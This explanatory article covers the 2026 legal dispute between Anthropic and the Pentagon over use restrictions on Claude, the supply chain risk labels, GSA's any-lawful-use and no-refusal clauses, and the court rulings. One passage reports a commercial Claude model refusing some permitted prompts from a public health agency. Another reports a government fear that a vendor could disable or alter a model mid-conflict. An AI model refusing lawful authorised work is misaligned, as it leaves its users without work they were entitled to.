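# Whether governments may compel AI developers to weaken safety safeguards through procurement or security labels

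## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and what is a safeguard?

Governments buy artificial intelligence from private developers, who usually limit what customers may do with it. Developers build some of those limits into the software, so that it declines certain requests, and write others into the contract as promises by the customer. A government that dislikes a limit can buy from someone else, but whether it may use its power to make the developer drop the limit is unsettled in American law. In 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results on this question under different statutes. Both cases arose from a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which now calls itself the Department of War.

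A government has roughly three ways to press a developer to drop a limit on how its model is used. The mildest is a condition of purchase, such as an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use the model for every purpose the law allows. A developer that refuses loses the sale but keeps its limit. A supply chain risk label goes further. It is a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it allows the government to exclude that supplier from certain contracts, even as a subcontractor. A defence firm that has built Claude into a military product may then have to remove it, so the developer also loses business with customers who had no dispute with it. The harshest is a direct order to supply the product without the limit. A developer can't avoid an order by giving up the sale, so it has to obey, go to court or break the law. The Pentagon demanded the contract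 condition from Anthropic, threatened the company with both a label and an order, and eventually applied the label.

### The layers of safeguard

A safeguard, in the broad sense, is any measure that limits harmful use or behaviour of an AI model, whether through training, software that monitors and blocks use, or contract terms. Judge Rita Lin sorted Claude's safeguards into three layers along these lines in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling that decided Anthropic's suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (the California court). Many of the facts in the ruling come from declarations that Anthropic filed, and Lin treated them as undisputed unless she noted otherwise.

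Anthropic's first safeguard is training, which uses alignment techniques to make Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably. A model trained this way declines some requests by itself. The second safeguard is software that runs alongside the commercial model, detects activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervenes. The third is the usage policy, in which users agree not to use Claude for "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready".

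The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers, rather than the commercial version. Claude Gov is a trained model like any other Claude, but Anthropic tailored it to government work, and it can, for example, analyse documents marked "Top Secret". Its monitoring layer is thin. Software gives each prompt a risk score and records it, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block anything or change how the model behaves. The usage policy is also looser than the public one. It permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, and *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (RedState, 2026) adds weapons development.

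The two restrictions at the centre of the dispute remained in that policy at all times. According to the declaration quoted by the California court, the policy "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". This summary does not specify how much collection counts as "mass" or how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being autonomous. The negotiators were still bargaining over one of those questions on the day Anthropic received the label.

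Both restrictions were only contract terms. The California court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and found that the company could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. If an analyst had used Claude Gov on the records of millions of Americans, Anthropic would have had no technical means of stopping it and probably no way of finding out.

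"Weakening a safeguard" can mean different things. On Anthropic's account, which the government did not rebut, a deployed Claude model is static and the company cannot alter it or shut it down. The only way to change its trained behaviour is to train a new model and swap it in. A government that wanted a trained refusal removed would therefore be asking for engineering work, and for a product that behaves differently for anyone who has it. Monitoring is easier to weaken, since an engineer can turn off the blocking or keep the logs from the developer. Claude Gov already ran in roughly this way. A clause in a usage policy can be removed by editing the text. The model's refusals stay the same, and the only difference is that the customer no longer breaks a promise by attempting a use the clause prohibited.

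On its face, the Pentagon's demand concerned only the policy. It could have grown to include the model's training if Claude Gov had refused tasks that a new contract allowed. A model's training can lead it to refuse tasks that the written terms permit, as happened on a small scale in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make it usable for the agency's work. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited this incident in court, but Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency thought the refusals malicious or even negligent.

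The two courts later emphasized different layers. Lin saw a contractual limit, while the majority of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", as the Associated Press reported in *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and also wrote these two restrictions into a contract.

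### From first use to the ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis company. That date comes from Lin's earlier ruling of 26 March 2026, the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov followed in March 2025, and the relationship went well for most of 2025. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, authorised Claude at the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up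 to $200 million. In August another agreement offered Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

The two restrictions were in force throughout. The Pentagon's own records contain no supply chain concern about Anthropic from before March 2026.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to deploy Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its use restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause covering the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic dates this demand to September in a later court filing, which The Vanguard USA describes in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

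Anthropic's reasons for keeping the restrictions were partly technical. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A better model could eventually remove both worries, but it would not change Anthropic's other reasons. The company held that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that giving up the restrictions would betray its founding purpose.

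The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and that it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as the radio station WFMD reported. But the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, had already ordered the any-lawful-use clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. In public, then, the parties were arguing less about whether the military should do these things than about whether a vendor's contract should forbid them. They did differ in substance over surveillance. If the law already bans all mass surveillance, the contract restriction has no further effect. If the law has gaps, as Anthropic believed, an any-lawful-use clause would allow some mass surveillance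 that Anthropic's restriction would forbid.

From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated by email and exchanged draft contract language. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor. Michael later declared that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Lin treated the same exchange as an offer of exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the policy itself. Anthropic could easily have meant this as flexibility while the Pentagon understood it as a veto.

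A second grievance concerned a military operation. According to RedState, a conservative news site, the dispute reached a crisis after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in a sensitive overseas mission. Press reports in the court record identify the mission as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The California court traced the complaint to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. The administrative record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the legality of the mission or something else, and Michael did not identify any step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

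Meanwhile, the argument had become public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. The only detailed account is Heck's, which the government has not disputed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and who would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February, the Pentagon would immediately label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the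 Pentagon and every other agency. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise defence orders, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. But he wrote that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

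### From the posts to the removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline ran out, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted on X, and like Trump he cited no statute. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and he directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", though the company was to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

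The bans in these posts went well beyond the contract in dispute. Read literally, Trump's covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's covered defence contractors that used Claude only for customer service. Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service the same day, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. On 28 February, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

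On Monday 2 March, after the posts, Michael signed a four-page memorandum setting out the Pentagon's reasons. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown during the contract talks from a "potentially manageable" negotiation into an unacceptable threat to national security. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms that bound the Pentagon more tightly than the law did, claimed a role in approving operations, become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. He also warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war.

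Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. The next day Anthropic received two letters from him under different procurement statutes. One cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), which covers sensitive national security systems. The other cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit quotes this second letter as stating that the company's products presented a supply chain risk in the Pentagon's "covered procurements" (Anthropic, 2026). The Section 3252 label was narrower than Hegseth's post. The government's lawyer told the California court at a hearing in March that contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Claude in their other business.

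Talks continued after the determination. The next morning, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei to say "I think we are very close here". *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the email from the court exhibits. Michael wrote that he had removed the word "unlawful" from the section on bulk collection, and that the only change he still required was "in accordance with" in place of "only as permitted under". The wording he wanted to replace could mean that some law must authorise the collection, whereas his could mean only that no law forbids it, and that difference is close to the whole disagreement about surveillance. Thezvi, who sides openly with Anthropic, takes the email as proof that the security rationale was false. Michael replied publicly that Anthropic was "pulling out all the stops to mislead", and that Heck had attended only 20 minutes of four months of negotiations.

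On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defence firms. Four days later Anthropic sued in the California court over Section 3252 and the February directives, and in the D.C. Circuit over Section 4713.

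On 27 August 2026 the California court held that the Section 3252 label and both February directives were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that the label also violated the statute it was issued under. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 label two to one, and Anthropic's 13 October petition for rehearing was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

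## May a government insist on buying AI without use restrictions?

Both sides in the Anthropic litigation accept that the Pentagon can buy its AI from another company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government in August, but it also described the Pentagon as "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A buyer that can refuse a deal can usually also set the terms on which it will buy, and American law has long treated the government this way.

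The standard authority is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel*, a 1940 Supreme Court decision. Congress had required companies with federal supply contracts to pay at least the prevailing local minimum wage, and several steel makers sued because they thought the secretary of labor had drawn the localities too widely. The Court dismissed the suit. It reasoned that the government may choose its suppliers and set its terms of purchase much as a private business does, and that a company has no legal right to a government contract on terms it prefers. *Perkins* was strictly a decision about who may sue, and later law has given disappointed bidders several routes into court. But the principle about terms has lasted, so a seller who dislikes a term generally has to turn down the sale.

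An any-lawful-use clause looks like an ordinary purchasing term, since the buyer wants a product with fewer use restrictions and the developer can refuse. Legal problems arise when a condition affects what the developer does for its other customers. How close the government has come to that depends on the wording of its policies.

### The Pentagon's policy

Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), covers use restrictions in one paragraph of its six pages. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured" within 180 days, by 8 July.

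The instruction is broad. Hegseth set no minimum contract value and made no exception for office work, and the words "through which" cover resellers and integrators as well as developers. He did not draft the clause or define "lawful". Under the ordinary meaning of the word, what the Pentagon may do with a model is limited by statutes, the Constitution and the Pentagon's internal policies, though the policies apply only until someone rewrites them. A developer that accepts the clause therefore agrees in advance to uses that become permissible later.

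The clause is a contract term that a developer could accept without changing its model, but other parts of the memorandum concern the model itself. Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and he gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to make benchmarks of "model objectivity" a primary criterion for purchases. He also told that office to get vendors' latest models into use within 30 days of their public release, because in his view "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That leaves a developer little time to train a separate military version, so the Pentagon's model is likely to be close to the public one.

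President Trump extended the policy beyond the Pentagon with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also binds the intelligence agencies. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* dates it to 6 June. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with the policy, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. They can grant waivers of up to a year but must report each waiver to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

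Trump's June memorandum targets a developer's capability to interfere. A purely contractual restriction like Anthropic's gives the developer no such capability, but a refusal trained into the model does prevent a use, at least until someone finds a way around it. Read literally, the memorandum is therefore stricter about a model's training than about its contract terms, roughly the reverse of Hegseth's clause. Trump may not have intended this, since his stated aim was a supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict", and a refusal that the buyer has found in testing before deployment is a different problem from a vendor who switches the system off during a war.

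### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for the civilian side of government, largely through its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies order from. On 6 March 2026, a day after the Pentagon ordered its components to remove Claude, GSA published a draft clause for AI contracts. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a vendor to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

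GSA's no-refusal rule did not require a vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. The draft would therefore have treated the three layers of safeguard differently. A conflicting usage policy would have had no force. Filters that run alongside the model would probably have had to be removed too, and Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) interprets the rule as covering such guardrails when they go beyond what the law requires. Trained refusals are harder to classify, because a model that declines a lawful task as it was trained to do appears to be refusing on the basis of a discretionary policy, yet the developer would not have had to train the refusal away. The most workable reading is that vendors would have had to switch off any safeguard they could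 disable without changing the model's weights, and could have left the rest.

Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026) presents the draft clause as a general version of the demand the Pentagon had made of Anthropic. It objects most to the draft's reach, since a vendor would have been responsible for the compliance of every company whose AI it used, including companies with no government contract. Its hypothetical example is a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and has to vouch for the developer of the underlying model, even though it buys access on click-through terms it cannot negotiate. Vendors on the GSA schedule would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place.

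The same article overstates when it calls the terms "take-it-or-leave-it" and says that the clause prohibits safety restrictions. The last paragraph of GSA's draft allowed an agency and a vendor to revise several parts of the clause by agreement when the agency placed an order, including the part that contained the licence and the no-refusal rule. An agency could therefore have accepted a vendor's use restriction. But the vendor's restrictions would no longer have applied by default, and the vendor would have had to negotiate each one with each agency.

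Industry pushed back, and GSA postponed the clause to a later schedule update and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 17 June GSA (2026) published a new draft and asked for comments before deciding between a temporary policy and a formal regulation. The draft pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also required GSA to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

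The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence in its August comments (PSC 2026). It still found the scope unclear, and it called the duties that vendors had to pass on to developers of open-weight models unworkable. Anyone can download and run such a model, often without dealing with its developer, which leaves the vendor with nobody to pass the duties to. PSC's complaints were mostly about cost, data ownership and who is responsible for whom. Contractors who resell another company's model have no particular reason to defend its safeguards.

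GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is formally a class deviation, an instruction to GSA's buyers to depart from the existing regulation, although the headline of one legal commentary, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), calls it a rule. A deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation, under terms that Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, set for a wider set of deviations in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (2026). Koses also let contracting officers add changes to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor should get something in return. Formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is still to come, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards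 Take Effect*.

The final clause is narrower than either draft. It applies only when a large language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It generally doesn't cover a contractor's use of AI in its own back office. Like the March draft, it requires vendors to tell the government within seven days of a material change that reduces a model's safety guardrails, so GSA evidently regards some safeguards as part of what it is paying for.

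The clause still overrides the vendor's commercial agreements, as Mondaq notes, and industry had objected to this because federal purchasing rules otherwise favour standard commercial terms. If the contract gives the agency a right to use the model for all lawful purposes, that right overrides any conflicting use restriction in the vendor's policy. Without such a right, the restriction may not conflict with anything in the contract.

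### A condition on how the model behaves

The any-lawful-use policies remove limits on AI use, while a separate executive order addresses what models should output. Trump signed the order, titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, seven months before GSA's first draft. It directs agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, covers factual accuracy and the admission of uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not skew its answers towards "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion, the example the order names. A developer can meet part of the neutrality principle through disclosure, for instance by showing the standing instructions it gives the model. The order also allows for exceptions on national security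 systems.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to write the principles into their contracts for language models and to collect documents such as the vendor's acceptable use policy and its published description of the model. OMB also declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", as Mondaq quotes it. That wording could expose vendors to claims under the False Claims Act. A contractor that bills the government while knowingly breaking a material term can owe triple damages under the Act, so a vendor that signs and then fails to comply may end up much worse off than one that never bid.

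GSA had been moving in this direction since August 2025, when it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its schedule and a senior official said the agency was looking for models with "freedom from ideological bias", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. Both 2026 drafts copied the principles in detail, and the June draft also barred vendors from introducing partisan bias through training data or fine-tuning. GSA cut nearly all of this from the final clause. The clause, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, requires vendors to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to give accurate and objective answers to factual questions. The government keeps the right to test the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend its use at any time.

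The change pleased several critics. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* takes its title from the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University. She also pointed out that GSA's options are limited while the executive order stands. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worried that officials could define "ideological" however they want. Her worry also applies to safeguards. If a model answers a lawful request but adds an unrequested warning about civil liberties, evaluators might disagree about whether the warning is a safety feature or unsolicited ideology.

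### Two limits on conditions

The Constitution limits the terms the government may set. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it is free to withhold that benefit. The leading modern case on speech is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had funded private groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, on the condition that they not spend the money promoting the legalisation of prostitution and that they have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups challenged the policy requirement, partly because it would have governed what they could say with their own money, and the Supreme Court struck it down 6–2.

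Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a condition may define what the government is paying for, but may not use the payment to control speech outside the funded programme. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court had upheld a condition of the first kind, which barred clinics with federal family-planning money from counselling patients about abortion within the funded project but left them free to do so elsewhere. Roberts conceded that the distinction is not always clear, because a government can describe its programme so broadly that any condition seems to fall inside it.

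The doctrine is harder for an AI developer to invoke, for two reasons. First, *Alliance for Open Society* concerned grants, and a government has a stronger claim to specify a tool it buys for its own use than to specify other people's work that it subsidises. Second, the condition must burden a constitutional right. The AIDS groups had to profess a belief, which is plainly a matter of speech, whereas a developer can sign an any-lawful-use clause without professing anything and still say publicly that some lawful uses are wrong. A developer might argue that the answers it trains its model to give are the developer's own expression. This argument is stronger against the neutrality principle, which is openly about what a model says, but courts have not settled whether a model's output is its developer's speech.

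The other limit comes from labour law, which distinguishes the government as buyer from the government as regulator. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies for three years if they had broken federal labour law three times within five years, and argued that it was only choosing how to spend its money. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the rule was meant to punish labour violations rather than to get better goods. The D.C. Circuit, which also upheld the Section 4713 label this September, applied that reasoning to the federal government in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996). President Clinton had barred federal contracts with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The court held that a policy governing labour relations at thousands of companies was regulation, whatever its effect on the supply of goods. By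 contrast, the Supreme Court in 1993 let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement on a single harbour clean-up, because the agency was managing its own project as a private owner might.

In both *Gould* and *Reich*, the purchasing rule was pre-empted because it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which already set the penalties for unfair labor practices and allowed employers to hire permanent replacements. No comparable statute gives an AI developer the right to keep a use restriction, so neither case would invalidate an any-lawful-use clause. A developer could still use the test from these cases, which is whether a condition concerns the performance of the contract or the supplier's conduct elsewhere, but would need some other law to base the challenge on. The First Amendment is one candidate. Another is the procurement legislation itself, because a president needs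 authority from Congress to impose purchasing policy, and federal appeals courts split in 2022 and 2023 over whether that authority extended to a vaccination requirement for contractors' employees.

### One clause in two versions

Suppose a developer sells the same model to the public and to a federal agency. The public version declines to trace named people through bulk location data, and the developer's usage policy forbids the practice. The agency has legal authority to do this tracing and wants to use the model for it.

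In the narrow version of the contract, the agency gets a copy without the restriction. The developer exempts the agency from its usage policy and turns off the filter, and the agency pays for extra training so that its copy stops refusing. This is the strongest sort of demand a buyer can make about its own purchase, and it probably passes both tests. The condition defines the product, and the developer can still sell the restricted model to everyone else and argue publicly that the practice is wrong. A private customer could ask for the same custom work. Under *Perkins*, a developer that objects to the work can give up the sale.

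The wide version also requires the developer to remove the refusal from its commercial model and the ban from its public usage policy to be eligible for the contract. This does not improve the agency's own use of the model, since its copy already does what it needs. The added condition is open to legal challenge but not certainly unlawful. Under *Alliance for Open Society*, it reaches outside the programme, and a court would strike it down if it accepted that the refusal or the published policy is protected speech. Under *Gould* and *Reich*, it looks like regulation, because it sets the terms on which a company deals with the public, but a court that took this view would still have to find a law that the condition breaks.

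The government's best reply would be that there is only one product, the commercial model, and that this model is therefore the programme. It could say that it buys the commercial model because it wants each new release within 30 days and cannot wait for a special edition. Roberts's warning about programmes defined too broadly closely fits this reply. The facts also partly undercut it, since Anthropic already made Claude Gov separately from its commercial models, and Trump's June memorandum expressly allows agencies to use customised versions.

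None of the federal policies contains the added sentence. Hegseth's clause and GSA's March draft concern the system the government uses, although the March draft also covered upstream developers with no contract of their own. The neutrality principle and the final GSA clause come closer to the legal limit because they concern how a developer designs and trains a model, and developers do much of that work once for all their customers. A large company can afford to train a separate government version. A smaller one may find it cheaper to change the single model it sells to everybody, leaving the public with fewer safeguards even though no official asked for that. A court would probably treat this as the developer's own business decision, since *Alliance for Open Society* concerned what a condition requires rather than what it makes convenient. Rival developers that want Pentagon business face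 the same choice.

A developer that refuses even the narrow version can lose the contract. Any further government action against it raises a separate question, particularly if the developer has publicly explained its refusal, because the First Amendment also protects contractors against retaliation for their speech.

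## Can an openly stated safety restriction count as a supply chain risk?

Besides refusing to buy from Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The government has not shown that Anthropic secretly tampered with Claude, and the Pentagon had used the model under the two restrictions from the start. The labels could therefore be upheld only if the legal definition of a supply chain risk covers a supplier that openly limits its product. The two statutes define the term differently, and the courts reached different conclusions.

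### What Congress wrote

Congress created the Section 3252 power in 2010. The Senate report, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its August order, warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. In its 2012 instructions for using the power, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

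Section 4713, which dates from 2018, gives a similar power to the head of any federal agency and defines the risk more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in Anthropic v. Department of War, did not mention enemies when he described the law's purpose as stopping agencies from using information technology that poses a risk to national security.

Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one publicly reported use of either power before the Anthropic dispute, and that was in September 2025. The courts therefore had little past practice to go on and relied mostly on the wording of the statutes.

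| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system's design, operation and so on | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted function, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product's design, operation and so on |
| Effect of the acts | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the product or the information on it |
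| Systems covered | National security systems, and technology that the Pentagon buys to include in them | Information technology that the agency buys, directly or through subcontractors |
| Main steps before exclusion | Consult procurement officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available; notify committees of Congress. Pentagon rules add a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond; make the same written finding; specify the class of actions the agency may take |
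| Urgency exception | None | The agency head may delay notice to the supplier if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
| Reviewing court | A federal district court, under the general law on agency decisions | The D.C. Circuit only, on a petition within 60 days of notice |

The two statutes require almost identical written findings, but their procedures suggest that Congress had different suppliers in mind. Section 3252 gives the supplier no chance to respond before the agency acts. Lin supposed that Congress left out the usual protections for contractors because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. Section 4713, the newer law, normally lets the supplier respond first. This makes more sense if Congress expected some suppliers to be ordinary companies that might have a valid defence, which slightly favours a broad reading of Section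 4713.

### Which business each measure cut off

Suppose a software firm uses Claude in three products: an intelligence-analysis system it builds for the Pentagon under a classified contract, a grants database it runs for the Department of Agriculture, and a document tool it sells to private companies. The February directives and the two labels would have affected the firm very differently.

| Measure | Classified Pentagon contract | Agriculture contract | Private customers |
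|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Claude must go, after a phase-out of up to six months | Claude must go | No effect |
| Hegseth's directive | Claude must go | Claude must go | Claude must go |
| Section 3252 label | Claude must go if it is part of a national security system | No effect | No effect |
| Section 4713 label | Claude must go | No effect | No effect |

Trump addressed his directive to agencies, so the firm could have kept Claude in its private product but not in the other two, because an agency that uses the firm's database also uses the Claude inside it. Agencies understood the directive this way. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", meaning subcontractor. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.

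Under Hegseth's directive, a firm with one Pentagon contract would have had to stop using Claude in all its work, while a competitor with no military work could have kept using it. Lin called this a "secondary boycott", a labour law term for putting pressure on a company through the businesses that deal with it.

The Section 3252 label was much narrower. It covered national security systems, which are those used for purposes such as intelligence or the command of forces. It would therefore cover the firm's analysis system, but not equipment that the firm acquired only incidentally to the contract.

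The Section 4713 label covers the Pentagon's information technology whether or not it is part of a national security system. The Pentagon's notice, which Anthropic (2026) quoted in its petition, provided for every procurement action the statute allows, including Anthropic's exclusion from subcontracts. The label doesn't apply to the Department of Agriculture, because Hegseth can make this finding only for his own department. The D.C. Circuit panel noted in an April order that contractors could still use Claude on work they were not doing for the Pentagon (reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

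That boundary is hard to apply inside a single company. Suppose the firm's accountants also use Claude for accounts that include the Pentagon contract. The standard federal clause forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it is unclear whether the phrase covers an accounting or personnel tool that supports the work indirectly. Pentagon suppliers have also received requests, in varying forms, to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products. Some may drop Claude altogether to be safe, in which case a label limited to Pentagon work would have much of the effect of Hegseth's original ban.

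### The California ruling

Lin held that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity exceeded his authority. Section 3252 does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies, or make every defence contractor stop dealing with it. According to Parloff, who covered the hearing live for Lawfare, the government's lawyer accepted that Hegseth had no authority beyond the procurement actions the statute covers.

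Section 3252 permits this type of action, so Lin had to decide whether Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk, and she held that it did not. According to National Law Review's summary of her reasoning, the statute requires an adversary who engages in sabotage or subversion, and a company that enforces contractual restrictions in good faith is doing neither. The history of the negotiations supports her conclusion. A saboteur would have had good reason to sign the any-lawful-use clause and keep quiet, but Anthropic stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

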